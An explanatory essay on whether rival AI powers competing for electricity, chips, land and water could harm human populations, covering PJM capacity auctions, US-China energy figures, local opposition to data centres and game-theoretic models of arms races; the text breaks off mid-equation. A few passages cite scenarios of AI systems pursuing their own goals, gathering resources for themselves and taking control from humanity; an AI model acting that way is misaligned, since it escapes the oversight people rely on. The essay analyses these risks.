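# Rivalry between AI powers for energy and resources, and the risk to human populations

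## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Rivalry between the states and companies that control artificial intelligence is one of several ways some writers fear the technology could do great harm to human populations. Powerful AI systems run on electricity and chips, which in turn take land, water and metals, so each competitor has a reason to gather more of these. The same is true of an ordinary industrial race, but these writers fear for whole populations because a state or company with enough capable machines might stop needing people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and would then have less reason to care what its expansion did to them.

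An *AI power* is a state, company or alliance that controls advanced AI and can use it to act on a large scale. *Advanced AI* is AI that can do most of the work people are now paid for, using robots where needed. Today's leading developers and the governments behind them only partly fit the definition of an AI power.

### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Several rivals control advanced AI.
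2. The strength of each rival grows with the energy, land and materials it commands.
3. A rival that holds back loses ground to the others.
4. The rivals no longer depend on people.
5. People use or occupy what the rivals want, or can block their plans.

If all five premises hold, an AI power would lose little by harming people (premise 4) or would benefit from it (premise 5), and perhaps both.

Two governments with advanced AI become rivals only if they have some further reason to compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the usual one from international relations: no authority stands above states, threats can appear without warning and help may not come, so each state relies on its own strength. On this view, a state can race without wanting to dominate. Companies answer to courts and regulators, so the reasoning applies to companies only where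 a government backs them or cannot restrain them.

Premise 2 rests on how advanced AI would change production. A country's output has always depended heavily on how many people it has and how skilled they are. If machines can do the work, the size of the workforce depends instead on chips and the electricity to run them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore treats automated labour as a possible source of economic competitiveness. A government can order more power stations but not more land, which is the standard example of a *fixed factor*, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. When a fixed factor limits production, one side can get more of it only if someone else has less.

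A power that holds back can lose ground because, in a *contest*, each side's share of a prize depends on what it spends relative to the others. Suppose shares are proportional to spending. Two powers that spend 10 each get half the prize each. If both go up to 20, they still get half each, and each is 10 poorer. But if only one goes up to 20, the other's share falls to a third. Fear can also drive up spending where there is no prize. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. An agreement to stop might help everyone and still fail because of a *commitment problem*, in which the sides cannot make a bargain because one of them could gain by breaking it later.

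Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, stated the premise on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025. He said that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group adopts something that gives it an edge, the others adopt it too or lose resources to that group. The result need not be good for anyone in particular, and Dafoe notes that the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

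Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this picture. When they study particular inventions closely, they find people with competing visions making choices, and many dead ends. They also object that talk of inevitability stops citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that their methods suit close-up narratives but are poor at explaining trends across whole civilisations. That seems fair, but Premise 3 is about these particular rivals and resources, and it could be false even if competition has driven most of history.

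*Dependence on people* is a ruler's need for a population's labour, taxes, military service or consent. Some governments already depend on their people less than others. A *resource rent* is income from a natural resource beyond the cost of extracting it, and a *rentier state* is one that funds itself mainly from such rents rather than by taxing its people. Oil states are the familiar example, but even they need guards, clerks and engineers. Advanced AI might remove that need too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that military and government leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone, then stage a coup without winning over any human supporters.

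This kind of dependence mostly protects people from their own rulers. People abroad may matter to a foreign power as customers or cheap labour, but they have more often been kept safe by their own army, their allies or distance. So premise 4 is mainly about how an AI power would treat the people it governs, and the balance of military force matters more for everyone else.

Some of these premises are about AI and others are about politics, so they need different kinds of evidence. Engineers and economists can test the claim about AI that strength grows with energy and materials. The claim that whoever holds back falls behind is about politics. Premise 1 involves both, since it depends on how widely the technology spreads and on whether its owners are at odds. Premise 4 also involves both, because it depends on whether machines can replace a workforce and an army, and on whether rulers who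 need people less treat them worse. There is a long historical record to consult on the political question. Premise 5 depends partly on physical supply and partly on who holds votes, permits and weapons.

### Three ways to be an obstacle

An *obstacle* is a population that uses a resource a power wants, lives on land it wants, or can block its plans.

People may be *consumers of the same resource* as an AI power. If a town and a data centre share a grid and the data centre's owner can pay more, the price of electricity goes up and poorer households go without something they used to have, even if nobody intends to harm them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical extreme in which people cannot afford necessities in an economy that is rich by every usual measure. More supply would relieve the pressure, and an AI power has its own reasons to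 build it.

*Occupants of land* can be in an AI power's way even if they consume almost nothing. A village on top of a mineral deposit obstructs mining because of where it is, and building a new power station would not change that. The AI power can buy the villagers out, mine somewhere else or drive them off. Its choice depends on what the land is worth, whether the villagers hold title to it, and whether anyone will enforce that title.

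*Political opponents* are voters who turn down a permit, workers who strike, legislators who tax, or rebels. They may consume little and live elsewhere, but a power wants them to stop opposing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a state comes to view people as "potential threats or inconveniences to be managed".

However, opposition is hard to reconcile with premise 4. If a population can stop a power's plans, the power still needs its consent and has a reason to bargain. If the population can do nothing, it is not an obstacle in this sense. The argument is therefore strongest where people can delay a project or make it expensive but cannot prevent it. It is hard to say how common that situation would be once police and armies run on machines.

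### The scale of harm

The harms in question vary widely in severity. The mildest is that households pay more for electricity. Displacement, in which people lose their homes or land with or without compensation, is more serious. Deprivation means that people fall towards or below the *subsistence level*, the least income or resources on which a person can live. The most severe harm is *mass killing*, the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat.

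These outcomes are ranked by severity, but events need not pass through them in order, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If a household's electricity bill rises after a data centre opens nearby, that is evidence that the two compete for power. But the utility still earns money from the household and would lose it if the household left, so the same bill is also evidence that the utility depends on people. Displacement requires somebody with the authority or the force to move people, which a high price alone does not provide. Large-scale deprivation requires wages, savings, family, charity and the state all to fall short together. Mass killing requires an intention to kill and the means to do it. Evidence for a more severe outcome is not evidence for a milder one either. For example, a massacre that grew out of ethnic hatred is weak evidence of what competition for electricity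 would do.

Deaths on the largest scale could happen without anyone ordering a mass killing. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, personally estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of these. He thinks the most likely process is that automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people, and humanity dies out as a result.

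### AI that does what its owner asks

The worry about rival AI powers applies even if the AI does exactly what its owner asks. By contrast, Critch's scenario ends with AI in control, as do many of the best-known accounts of AI catastrophe, in which a machine pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is structural, because competitive pressure leads everyone to act in ways that are in no one's interest. Accidents come from failings in the organisations that build AI, and "rogue AIs" are a problem internal to the systems. Rivalry over resources falls mainly under the AI race, but it is also malicious use if a government sets out to get rid of a population.

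*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) ends with a scenario closer to this argument, in which humans do not or cannot assert ownership of very intelligent machines, and the machines gather resources for themselves. If the machines had an owner, the pressure on land and energy could look much the same, since a data centre draws the same current whoever controls it. But the remedies differ a good deal, because an owner is a person or an institution that courts can fine, voters can remove and other states can deter or bargain with.

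The difference also matters for AI safety research, much of which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. This danger would remain even if that research succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the goals its operators specified. Obedience could even make things worse. The loyal systems that Forethought describes are dangerous because they would not refuse orders that a human soldier or official might.

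The two worries can still overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues list the pressure on states and companies to cede control to AI systems as one danger of a race. A government that hands such systems one decision after another to keep pace with its rivals may end up owning them in name only.

### Where the idea comes from

The political half of the argument is older than modern AI. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly compares rulers to racketeers and portrays Europe's war makers as "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs". He argues that in the course of fighting wars, they extracted resources from their subjects, built up an apparatus to do it and made alliances with particular social classes. Kulveit and colleagues take from a book Tilly published in 1990 the claim that this reliance on citizens pushed states to become more inclusive and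 responsive. Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) is about governments that live on oil revenue and can rely less on their citizens.

In December 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz revived Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that scarcity keeps human numbers in check, but with AI outbidding people for land and energy. Garfinkel argued in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) that automation could make labour less valuable and so weaken elites' reasons to accept democracy. In December 2024, Morgan MacInnes and colleagues brought rivalry between states back into the discussion with "Anarchy as Architect", published in *International Studies Quarterly*, on how competition shapes states' internal character. Kulveit and colleagues combined these ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and later that year Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, likened states and companies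 that live on AI revenue to rentier states. Of these works, *Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to containing all five premises, but it mainly argues that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, which is a milder case than a power clearing people off their land to outdo a rival.

### What would have to be shown

1. *Several rivals.* Two or more powers would have to reach advanced AI close enough together that none can dictate to the rest, and would have to stay at odds. One runaway leader would make the premise false. So would a settlement that held.
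2. *Strength from resources.* Each further power station or mine would have to go on adding to a power's strength at the scale in question. If returns fall off quickly, or if better chips and software deliver the same gains for less energy, the hunger for resources has a limit.
3. *Holding back loses ground.* A power that stopped at some level would have to lose something it could not win back. It is not enough to observe that rivals do race, since they may be racing out of habit or misjudgement.
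4. *No dependence on people.* Labour, taxes, military service and consent would all have to become dispensable, because a ruler who has automated three of them still has a reason to look after the people who supply the fourth. And there would have to be evidence that rulers who need people less do treat them worse.
5. *People in the way.* What people use or occupy would have to be worth taking. Suppose households use a third of the electricity and an AI power wants ten times today's total. Cutting off every household would supply less than 4% of the increase. The case is stronger for a particular piece of land with no good substitute, and for opponents who can hold up the whole expansion.

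Even if all five assumptions hold, they show only that an AI power would have a motive and little to lose. Whether it acted on that motive would depend on what the alternatives cost. Buying people out, supporting them from a small part of a very large income, or building somewhere else might be cheaper than force. Force might also bring in other states or split the government that used it, and some of those in charge might refuse to use it. Anyone who predicts a given harm on the scale therefore has to show that these restraints would fail to prevent it. Most of them are strongest against mass killing.

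## What are AI powers competing for today, and who pays?

The United States and China come closest today to being AI powers, and each is building data centres as fast as it can find electricity and chips for them. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, more than all of France, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use about 950 by 2030. *The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, gives these figures and adds that the electricity used by AI data centres rose by half in 2025. The IEA expects the two countries to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030.

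### Electricity in the two countries

China generates much more electricity than the United States and is adding capacity much faster. In 2025 it generated 2.4 times as much (Yew and Wen, 2026, *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*). It also added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, according to its own energy agency (Bloomberg, *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*, in The Business Times). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The United States added 55 gigawatts, according to *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The ten-to-one ratio overstates the difference in usable power, because much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum for most of the year.

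Data centres also put less strain on the Chinese grid than on the American one. The estimates of their current electricity use come from Li (2026), *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The article's American figures come from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | about 4,400 TWh | 10,600 TWh |
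| Generating capacity added, 2025 | 55 GW | 543 GW |
| Data centres' use | 192 TWh in 2024 (4.7% of the total) | 170 TWh in 2025 (1.6%) |
| Data centres' share of demand growth, 2024–30, as BloombergNEF projects it | 38% | 6% |
| Data centres' share of all demand in 2030, as BloombergNEF projects it | almost 7% | 2% |
| The same share in official or government-laboratory projections | 11.8% | about 6% |

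The last two rows show how little anyone knows about 2030. The two projections for China differ by a factor of three.

Many of the loudest warnings about electricity come from sources with reasons to make the American shortage sound severe. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres, called electrical power the limiting factor for AI at Davos in January 2026. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China while urging Washington to clear the way for new power plants. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describes electricity as the factor that most limits the United States. But observers with less at stake also describe a shortage. BloombergNEF warned of effective shortfalls in some US markets by 2030, and some American utilities have told data-centre developers to wait years for a connection. A Shanghai consultant quoted in the Bloomberg report called getting a connection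 in China "a non-issue".

In the United States, electricity that can be supplied soon is scarce at almost any price. Webster and Willey put energy at only 2–6% of the cost of training an AI model, most of which goes on hardware and staff. If the price of electricity doubled, training would cost a few per cent more. The average American household spends about $200 a month on electricity and would notice the same doubling at once. Higher prices therefore do little to deter data centres from competing with households for electricity.

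The United States and China draw on separate electricity supplies, so their rivalry over electricity is a race to build new supply. Nearly all the competition over existing supply is between data centres and other users of the same grid. Equipment is a partial exception. The United States imports transformers from several countries, including China, and three manufacturers supply most of the world's large gas turbines, so buyers compete for them worldwide. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites costs of $1,116–1,427 per kilowatt for efficient gas plants due in 2026 and 2027, and estimates of around $3,000 per kilowatt for newer projects.

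### Chips and rare earths

China would be ahead in AI if electricity alone decided the race. Early in 2026, however, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, judged Chinese AI companies to be about six months behind the best Western ones. He has a stake in the comparison, but few people dispute that the United States has the advantage in chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

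China has a comparable hold over rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, motors, disk drives and weapons. It mines well over half of the world's supply and refines about nine-tenths. In April 2025, during a tariff fight, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. It announced wider controls that October, then suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with Washington. The United States has also relaxed its own restrictions at times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government took a quarter of the revenue.

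One side can withhold chips and refined metals from the other, but not electricity. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models the competition as a set of inputs (chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers) that a state can build up at home or attack abroad. In the model, a shortage of any one input limits growth however plentiful the others are, so a rival needs to restrict only the scarcest one. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already used drones against data centres. The model is a diagram of hypotheses with no numbers, so it cannot be used to predict how often states will choose sabotage over trade. In 2025 both governments used their leverage mainly to bargain.

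### How a data centre reaches a household bill

A large new load can raise household bills by three routes and lower them by one.

Data centres can raise the wholesale price of energy. In much of the United States, generators offer power to a grid operator, which calls on the cheapest plants first. The last plant needed sets the price for all of them (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*). A data centre that runs day and night makes the operator call on more expensive plants. The companies that buy power for households then pay more for every kilowatt-hour, even if those households use no more than before.

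Demand from data centres can also raise the price of *capacity*, which is a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest US grid, serves 67 million people across 13 states and Washington, DC. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, holds an auction to buy enough capacity to cover it, and pays every successful seller the same price. Companies that supply households pay a share of the cost and pass it on to their customers. The forecast includes data centres that haven't been built yet, so households can pay for capacity that those data centres never use.

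Customers also pay for the grid itself. When a utility builds a power line or a substation, regulators let it recover the cost from customers, plus a profit, and a formula divides the bill among them. A *Nature Energy* study of November 2026 by Fengqi You of Cornell University and colleagues, described in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers*, examined this division on four large US grids. Many of the formulas are based on past consumption, and a planned data centre has none, so existing customers pay for much of the work of connecting it. In 2025 data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs on these grids and paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, according to Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*.

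The same study found that households caused just under $3.5 billion of the spending but were billed more than $16 billion. Households overpaid by about $12.5 billion and data centres underpaid by about $5.1 billion, so data centres can explain at most about two-fifths of the excess, and the formulas would overcharge households even without data centres.

New customers can lower everyone else's bills because the grid has fixed costs. Power lines and plants cost about the same whether they are busy or half idle, so when a new customer uses spare capacity and pays its share of those costs, everyone else pays less. This works only while the grid has spare capacity or companies can add capacity cheaply. Neither has been true in PJM's territory for several years.

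### The PJM auctions

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the price of capacity rose more than ninefold in one auction and has stayed high since. The last column gives the reserve margin, which is how far total capacity exceeds forecast peak demand.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought times price | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
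| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

Data centres are a large part of the reason. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and attributes about 30 of those to data centres. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates their cost by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without their load. On that basis, data centres added $6.3 billion to the latest auction, or 38% of the total (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, they added $29.4 billion, or 46%.

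Phillips notes in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the $6.3 billion figure was preliminary and that Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, has argued for a separate auction for data centres. PJM says that many buyers have their own plants or long-term contracts and do not pay the auction price. If customers paid all $6.3 billion, it would come to about $94 a year for each person in the region, some of it through the bills of shops and factories. PJM once estimated that higher capacity costs would raise some household bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*.

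The extra money has bought little extra electricity. Lahvis and colleagues report that counting large new loads in the 2026/27 auction raised suppliers' revenue by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%. In the latest auction, PJM obtained 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target. PJM says the shortfall reduces reserves and increases risk but won't necessarily cause blackouts. High prices should attract builders, but gas projects in the region have recently taken an average of 7.4 years to get from application to connection agreement, while a data centre can open in two or three. Until supply catches up, most of the extra money goes from customers to the owners of existing plants.

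Customers could have paid even more without the price cap that PJM agreed on with the governors of its 13 states. The last three auctions all ended at that cap. Phillips cites a PJM simulation in which the latest auction would have ended at $554.72 and cost $29.7 billion without the cap. This is a clear case of politicians protecting households from a market, but PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment in new supply.

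### Have data centres raised prices overall?

Evidence up to 2024 suggests that data centres outside PJM have a fairly good record on electricity prices. Webster and Willey report that over the past five years, inflation-adjusted electricity prices in US states with fast-growing demand generally fell, or rose less than in states where demand was flat or shrinking. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found the same pattern in *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), but warned that recent trends in PJM may break it.

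A correlation like this does not show that data centres kept prices down. Developers look for cheap electricity, so they may have picked states where prices were going to stay low anyway. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, try to solve this problem using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. States with more planned highway tend to have more data centres today, and the planners could not have based the routes on electricity prices in the 2020s. The economists therefore use planned highway length to isolate the part of data-centre growth that electricity prices did not cause. They estimate that this growth cut the average residential customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024.

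Using highway length as a stand-in for data centres is clever but imperfect. It predicts data centres only weakly, although the paper uses a test that allows for this. Places with more highway also tend to have more open land, which may affect grid costs independently of data centres. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund.

Other economists find increases. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centors had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, describes a working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania on data centres added between 2020 and 2025. It found that these centres raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour (0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour), about 4% of the total rise, and industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour. An EconoTimes article is headlined *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised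 U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) mentions a Georgia Tech paper that found a small increase in a group of counties after the first data centre arrived.

Economists thus disagree about whether the national effect raises or lowers prices, but all of these estimates are small compared with the 29% rise in average electricity prices between 2019 and 2025. Storms, wildfires, fuel prices and the replacement of old equipment contributed more to that rise. In California, wildfire costs alone add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

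The reassuring results may be a poor guide to the future. *AI for AI (2026)*, a study of investment in power for data centres, notes that they come from years when demand grew modestly and power plants were underused. Watten and colleagues say that limits on new supply could reverse their finding. There are already signs of change. In 2025, residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

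*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 data-centre projects that developers have announced in Texas, which together would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, they add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs between May and October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase and grid charges cause the rest. If companies can build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents. The model assumes that planners add generation and transmission together at the lowest cost, which seldom happens on real grids. Not every announced project will go ahead.

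Averages also hide differences in who pays. Kantra reports that in the Cornell study, the share of households spending over 6% of their income on energy grew 76% more in the countryside than in cities. Residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for grid upgrades that serve data centres in Virginia. Maryland has few data centres, but Phillips reports that PJM's rules assign the state's customers $2 billion of the capital cost of power lines built for data centres.

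The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, warned that captive customers could also be left paying for plants and lines nobody needs if data-centre companies suffer large losses. Forecasts have already been wrong in both directions. At the summer peak of 2025, the large new loads in the zones around Chicago and northern Virginia were 14% and 12% above forecast, while in three other PJM zones the large loads that utilities had predicted did not appear at all. According to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026), consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast.

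Some households are already losing money, especially in PJM's territory. The loss is often a few dollars a month, and so far they have kept their electricity.

### Whose power goes first?

Price normally determines who gets electricity, but in an emergency someone has to choose whom to cut off. That choice shows more clearly than prices do whose needs are put first.

Texas puts households ahead of data centres when power is short. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, which includes most big data centres. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply when it has to shed load. The operator can also tell large customers to reduce their use or switch to backup generators during a grid emergency. Texas is not hostile to data centres, but its legislators remember February 2021, when a winter storm left millions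 of Texans without power for days.

PJM is still working on a "Connect and Manage" scheme, which would let large new loads join the grid on condition that PJM can cut them back when supplies are short. The market monitor thinks this is risky. According to Latitude Media's *Does PJM have the authority to approve flexible data centers?*, it filed a complaint with the federal energy regulator asking that new data centres either bring their own generation or wait until PJM can serve them reliably. The Cornell researchers estimate that data centres could reduce the need for costly grid upgrades by cutting their electricity use during just 22 peak hours a year.

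Some companies avoid the argument by leaving the grid. Li describes GW Ranch, a site of more than 8,000 acres in Texas where Amazon plans a data centre with its own 7.65-gigawatt gas plant. A site like this takes no power from the local grid, but its owner still competes for turbines and gas.

The federal government has mostly pushed the other way. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. In May, days before the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to shut it, the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep it running. The department has renewed the order repeatedly, and customers across much of the Midwest share the cost. In July the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, and on the same day Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and open federal land to them. These actions illustrate the argument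 that rivalry with China gives officials a reason to set aside objections they would otherwise have to hear out.

Yet the same White House felt it had to promise that households would not pay. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades their data centres need. The promise suggests that the government still needs those households' consent.

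### Local fights

Roughly 70% of Americans say they oppose having a data centre near them, a figure Watten and colleagues cite. Many towns have passed moratoriums, state legislators have introduced bills to ban new construction, and data centres became an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026. Li cites research that valued the projects blocked or delayed by local resistance at tens of billions of dollars in 2025, and at more than $130 billion in a later count. "Delayed" covers anything from a postponed hearing to a cancelled project. *Global Times* has an interest in emphasizing this opposition, but the research is by Data Center Watch and Carbon Direct, neither of which is part of the Chinese state.

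Residents have won some disputes over data centres. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for a large campus called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The same month a Virginia judge threw out the rezoning for a 2,100-acre data-centre district beside the Manassas battlefield, because the county had not given proper public notice.

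Other communities have failed to block projects. Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre in September 2025. The developer sued, and the township, which has a few thousand residents and a small budget, settled and let the project go ahead. In Memphis, the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines in July 2025, despite protests from neighbours worried about air quality. Even Tucson's victory was partial, since the developer took its plans to the surrounding county.

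People have done best where they held something a developer needed, such as a vote on a permit, or where they could get a court to enforce the rules. They have done worst where costs were passed on to them through a formula few of them had heard of. Both patterns fit premise 5 of the argument, that people can be in the way, and count against premise 4, that the powerful have stopped depending on them. American data-centre companies still need permits, grid connections and customers, and at least for now some of those depend on voters.

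### Water and land

Data centres' water use causes more alarm than the national totals justify, but it can matter a great deal locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than half of what American public water systems supply in a day. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after the city dropped a lawsuit to keep the figures from a newspaper. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly revoked Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago over its effect on an aquifer, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Air cooling usually takes more electricity, so saving water can shift the conflict back to electricity supply.

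Documented cases of displacement are much easier to find around mines than around data centres. Even a large data centre takes up little land compared with a mine or a reservoir, and developers usually buy from owners who want to sell, often at prices no farmer could match. Power lines for data centres, however, can be built without the landowner's consent. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered landowners in Maryland to let surveyors onto their property for a planned 67-mile line, which the grid operator PJM wants partly because of demand from data centres. If the state approves the line, the company behind it can use compulsory purchase to obtain a right of way. Most of those affected would keep their farms but have pylons on their land.

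Amnesty International and a Congolese partner organisation reported in 2023 that an expanding copper and cobalt mine in Kolwezi, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had forced residents out of a long-established neighbourhood, in many cases without enough compensation to buy a similar house elsewhere. It would be an exaggeration to blame AI for these evictions, since data centres are only one of many users of copper and most cobalt goes into batteries. But the evictions show what can happen when people with weak legal protection live on top of valuable minerals.

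Reports of such conflicts in China are scarce, but that is weak evidence that none exist. The Chinese government is steering new computing capacity towards the country's western regions, where land and energy are cheaper, and the IEA estimates that about 70% of the electricity used by Chinese data centres still comes from coal. Local officials there control the land and much of the press, so a village that lost its fields to a data centre or coal mine would struggle to publicise the loss.

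## Why would rivals keep taking more when all would gain by stopping?

American and Chinese officials could both decide that they would be better off ending the race and still fail to end it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several possible explanations. How hard the race would be to stop depends on which explanation is right.

### Three ways to rank the outcomes

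Suppose two AI powers can each hold back or race for more energy and chips. Four outcomes are possible, and the kind of race depends on how each power ranks them.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | best | second | best |
| Both hold back | second | best | second |
| Both race | third | third | worst |
| It holds back while its rival races | worst | worst | third |

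In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each power does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing wins an advantage over a rival that holds back and avoids defeat by one that doesn't. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. In the *stag hunt*, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a rabbit. Each wants to stay and leaves only for fear that another is about to. In *chicken*, the worst outcome is that both race, so each power tries to convince the other that it will never give way.

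*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memo that ranks outcomes in this way, for rival British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memo favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

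Which game an AI race resembles depends mainly on what a power expects from winning alone. If the winner gets a decisive advantage that it can control, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe it that way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that weighed those dangers properly would prefer that nobody raced, which makes the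 situation a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

Their argument is about superintelligence, and it applies less well to inputs such as copper and gas turbines, because nobody expects to lose control of those. A power that acquires more of them while its rival holds back is better off, unless its only use for them is to build superintelligence. So the scramble for inputs could be a prisoner's dilemma even if the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt.

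The distinction matters because a stag hunt should be easier to escape. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks it far-fetched that two or three states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, since they could just talk. Jervis is less hopeful, because a hunter who voices a suspicion makes the others more suspicious, and a government that sincerely wants the status quo cannot make its successors want it too.

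Players in a prisoner's dilemma can avoid a bad outcome if they meet repeatedly, because each can then respond to the other's cheating. Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when mutual restraint brings larger gains, when a breakdown would do more harm, and when cheating gains little. He thinks the most important factor is how much a side would lose if the other cheated. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States was secure enough to survive a Russian lead. Advocates of the programme thought that if the Russians built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The current disagreement about whether a lead of a few months in AI would matter is much the same.

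### How the search for safety turns into a search for resources

The security dilemma gives a state a reason to take resources even when it would otherwise be content with what it has. Jervis points out that because no international authority can guarantee their supplies in wartime, countries that are not self-sufficient try to control the sources themselves. This was partly why Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

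Such expansion tends to lead to more expansion, because each acquisition needs protecting. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that every few years the generals found a new region to guard because it protected the gateways to India, and that those gateways were "getting further and further away from India". An AI power that secured mines abroad would similarly want to protect the ports and sea lanes that connect it to them.

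Jervis finds the security dilemma milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same chips can be used to search for new drugs or plan an air campaign. A rival can photograph a data centre from space and estimate how much power it draws, but can't tell from this what the chips are being used for.

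Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, put this kind of spiral into equations between the world wars. Let x and y be the two sides' levels of arms, or here the energy that each devotes to the rivalry. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

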